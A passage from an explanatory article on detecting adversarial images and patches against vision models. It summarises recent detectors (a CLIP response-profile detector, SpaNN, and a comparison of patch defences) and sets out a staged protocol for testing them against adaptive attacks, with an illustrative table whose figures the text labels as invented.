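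*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), also from October, describes a detector that protects models like CLIP. The detector compares an image with 70 general phrases about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food. It condenses the pattern of similarities, and how that pattern changes when the image is slightly shifted or blurred, into 43 features for a small neural network trained on attacked images.

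The results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. These are the AUCs for CIFAR-10 with one version of CLIP:

| Attack | Unaware, same attack in training | Unaware, trained on PGD only | Detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.989 | – | 0.824 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.996 | 0.904 | 0.786 |
| Flow (bends the image slightly) | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.769 |

For comparison, the verifier had an AUC of 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and caught only 21.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Four detectors based on distances between CLIP's internal representations did worse in the same test, with average AUCs between 0.66 and 0.69. The description of the detector-aware attack is brief, so it is hard to judge how much effort went into the attack. The ranking is probably more reliable than the absolute numbers.

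### Patch detectors

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that replaces a small region of the image. An attacker can print it and hold it up to a camera, often to hide a person from an object detector, a model that finds and labels the objects in a scene. Patches are far easier to see than faint perturbations, but informed attackers can often get them past adversarial-image detectors too.

*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) examines the first layer of the target model, where a patch tends to produce a dense group of strongly active neurons. Earlier detectors used one threshold for "strongly active", and an attacker could stay just below it. SpaNN applies 20 thresholds, groups the active neurons at each one, and uses a small neural network to classify the image from how the groups change. It was 96.7% accurate on single patches that fooled an ImageNet classifier and 90.2%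 on patches that hid people in street photographs.

In the adaptive test, the attacker added SpaNN's average detection score to the loss, using seven weights from 0 to 0.95 and making five patches for each. As the weight rose, the patches became harder to detect, but their ability to hide people fell even faster, which favors the defender.

The same patches, though optimised only against SpaNN, also reduced the detection rates of two rival methods, Jedi and Themis, well below the rates their own papers had reported against adaptive attacks. The earlier adaptive tests were therefore probably too weak. But some of the drop may come from patches that no longer fooled the model, which the rates in this test include. Both rivals tend to ignore such patches because they raise an alarm only if covering the suspicious region changes the model's output.

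Byrd Victorica and colleagues also trained a version of SpaNN without any attacks, using clean images and random numbers as stand-ins for anomalies. Accuracy on single patches fell from 96.6% to 93.8% on ImageNet and from 95.7% to 84.2% on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday scenes. Clean images can therefore be enough to train a useful detector if its features are good, at least against attackers who are unaware of it.

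A larger comparison, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), tested 11 defences against 94 kinds of patch. One defence, LGS, looks for regions where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, much like a gradient-magnitude detector. Adding a smoothness term to the attacker's loss defeated it. Adaptive attacks hardly affected another defence, PAD. Zheng, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of obtaining useful gradients through its complex segmentation model. PAD's resistance is weak evidence of security, since the dropout detector also resisted attacks until someone found a better loss.

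Jedi was relatively robust in this comparison, which seems to conflict with the SpaNN study, but the two measured different things. A patch with less of the disorder that Jedi looks for may escape detection, but it is also worse at hiding people. The comparison also found that NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but that NutNet, which was only average at this, let the fewest attacks succeed. A test should therefore measure mainly whether attacks succeed, and treat the detection rate as secondary.

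### A test protocol

Before the first attack, the builder fixes the features, the forest and the threshold, and measures the false-positive rate on new clean images. A rate of 1% allows comparison with other work, and the builder can add whatever lower rate the service needs. The tests then go from easy to hard:

1. **Unaware attacks at several budgets.** Run PGD at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, and a minimal-change attack such as Carlini-Wagner. A detector that fails here needs no further testing.
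2. **Unseen attacks.** Use kinds that played no part in choosing the features or threshold, such as random search, low-frequency perturbations and slight bending of the image.
3. **Attacks on the detector alone.** Start from flagged images and try only to lower the anomaly score, ignoring the target model. If this fails even with a very large budget, the attack is broken and a joint attack built on it will prove nothing. For an isolation forest, the attack can minimise the distance to a clean feature vector, and the tester then checks that the real forest's score has fallen.
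4. **Joint attacks with growing effort.** Fool the target model and evade the detector together. Try several weightings, raise the number of steps from 10 to 1,000, restart from random points, and continue until extra effort stops helping. Repeat with a substitute forest for an attacker with limited knowledge.

An attack succeeds only if the saved image fools the target model and raises no alarm at the fixed threshold. The tester also records the attacker's best result for each image across all attacks, because a real attacker can choose which attack to use.

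The numbers in this table are invented. The hypothetical test uses 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the target model labels correctly. The attacker is limited to perturbations of at most 8/255, and the detector has a 1% false-positive rate.

| Attack (invented results) | Model fooled | Of these, flagged | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware PGD, 8/255 | 998 | 938 | 6.0% |
| Unaware PGD, 4/255 | 990 | 545 | 44.5% |
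| Unaware PGD, 2/255 | 930 | 93 | 83.7% |
| Unseen: low-frequency PGD, 8/255 | 870 | 52 | 81.8% |
| Detector alone, 8/255 | 310 | 5 | 30.5% |
| Joint, 10 steps | 960 | 520 | 44.0% |
| Joint, 100 steps | 955 | 110 | 84.5% |
| Joint, 1,000 steps | 960 | 38 | 92.2% |
| Joint, 1,000 steps, five restarts | 964 | 30 | 93.4% |
| Best attack on each image | – | – | 96.2% |

A limit of 8/255 permits smaller perturbations, and an attacker unaware of the detector who happened to use 2/255 would succeed 83.7% of the time. Someone who ran only the attack in the top row would miss this and could report that the detector catches 94% of successful attacks.

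The attack on the detector alone eliminated nearly every alarm, so the search for a lower anomaly score works, although most of the images no longer fooled the target model. The ten-step joint attack is too weak, because it does worse than an unaware attack that the same attacker could have used. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 raises the success rate by 7.7 percentage points, and five restarts add only 1.2 more. Further effort of the same kind would probably add little, though a different loss might add more.

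Tramèr's formula would have raised doubts after the first test. If the target model mislabels 5% of clean images, and the detector has a 1% false-positive rate and lets 6% of attacks through, the formula implies a classifier with 88% accuracy at 4/255. If the builder changes the features or the threshold to stop the joint attacks, they must repeat the tests with new images and an attack rewritten for the new detector.
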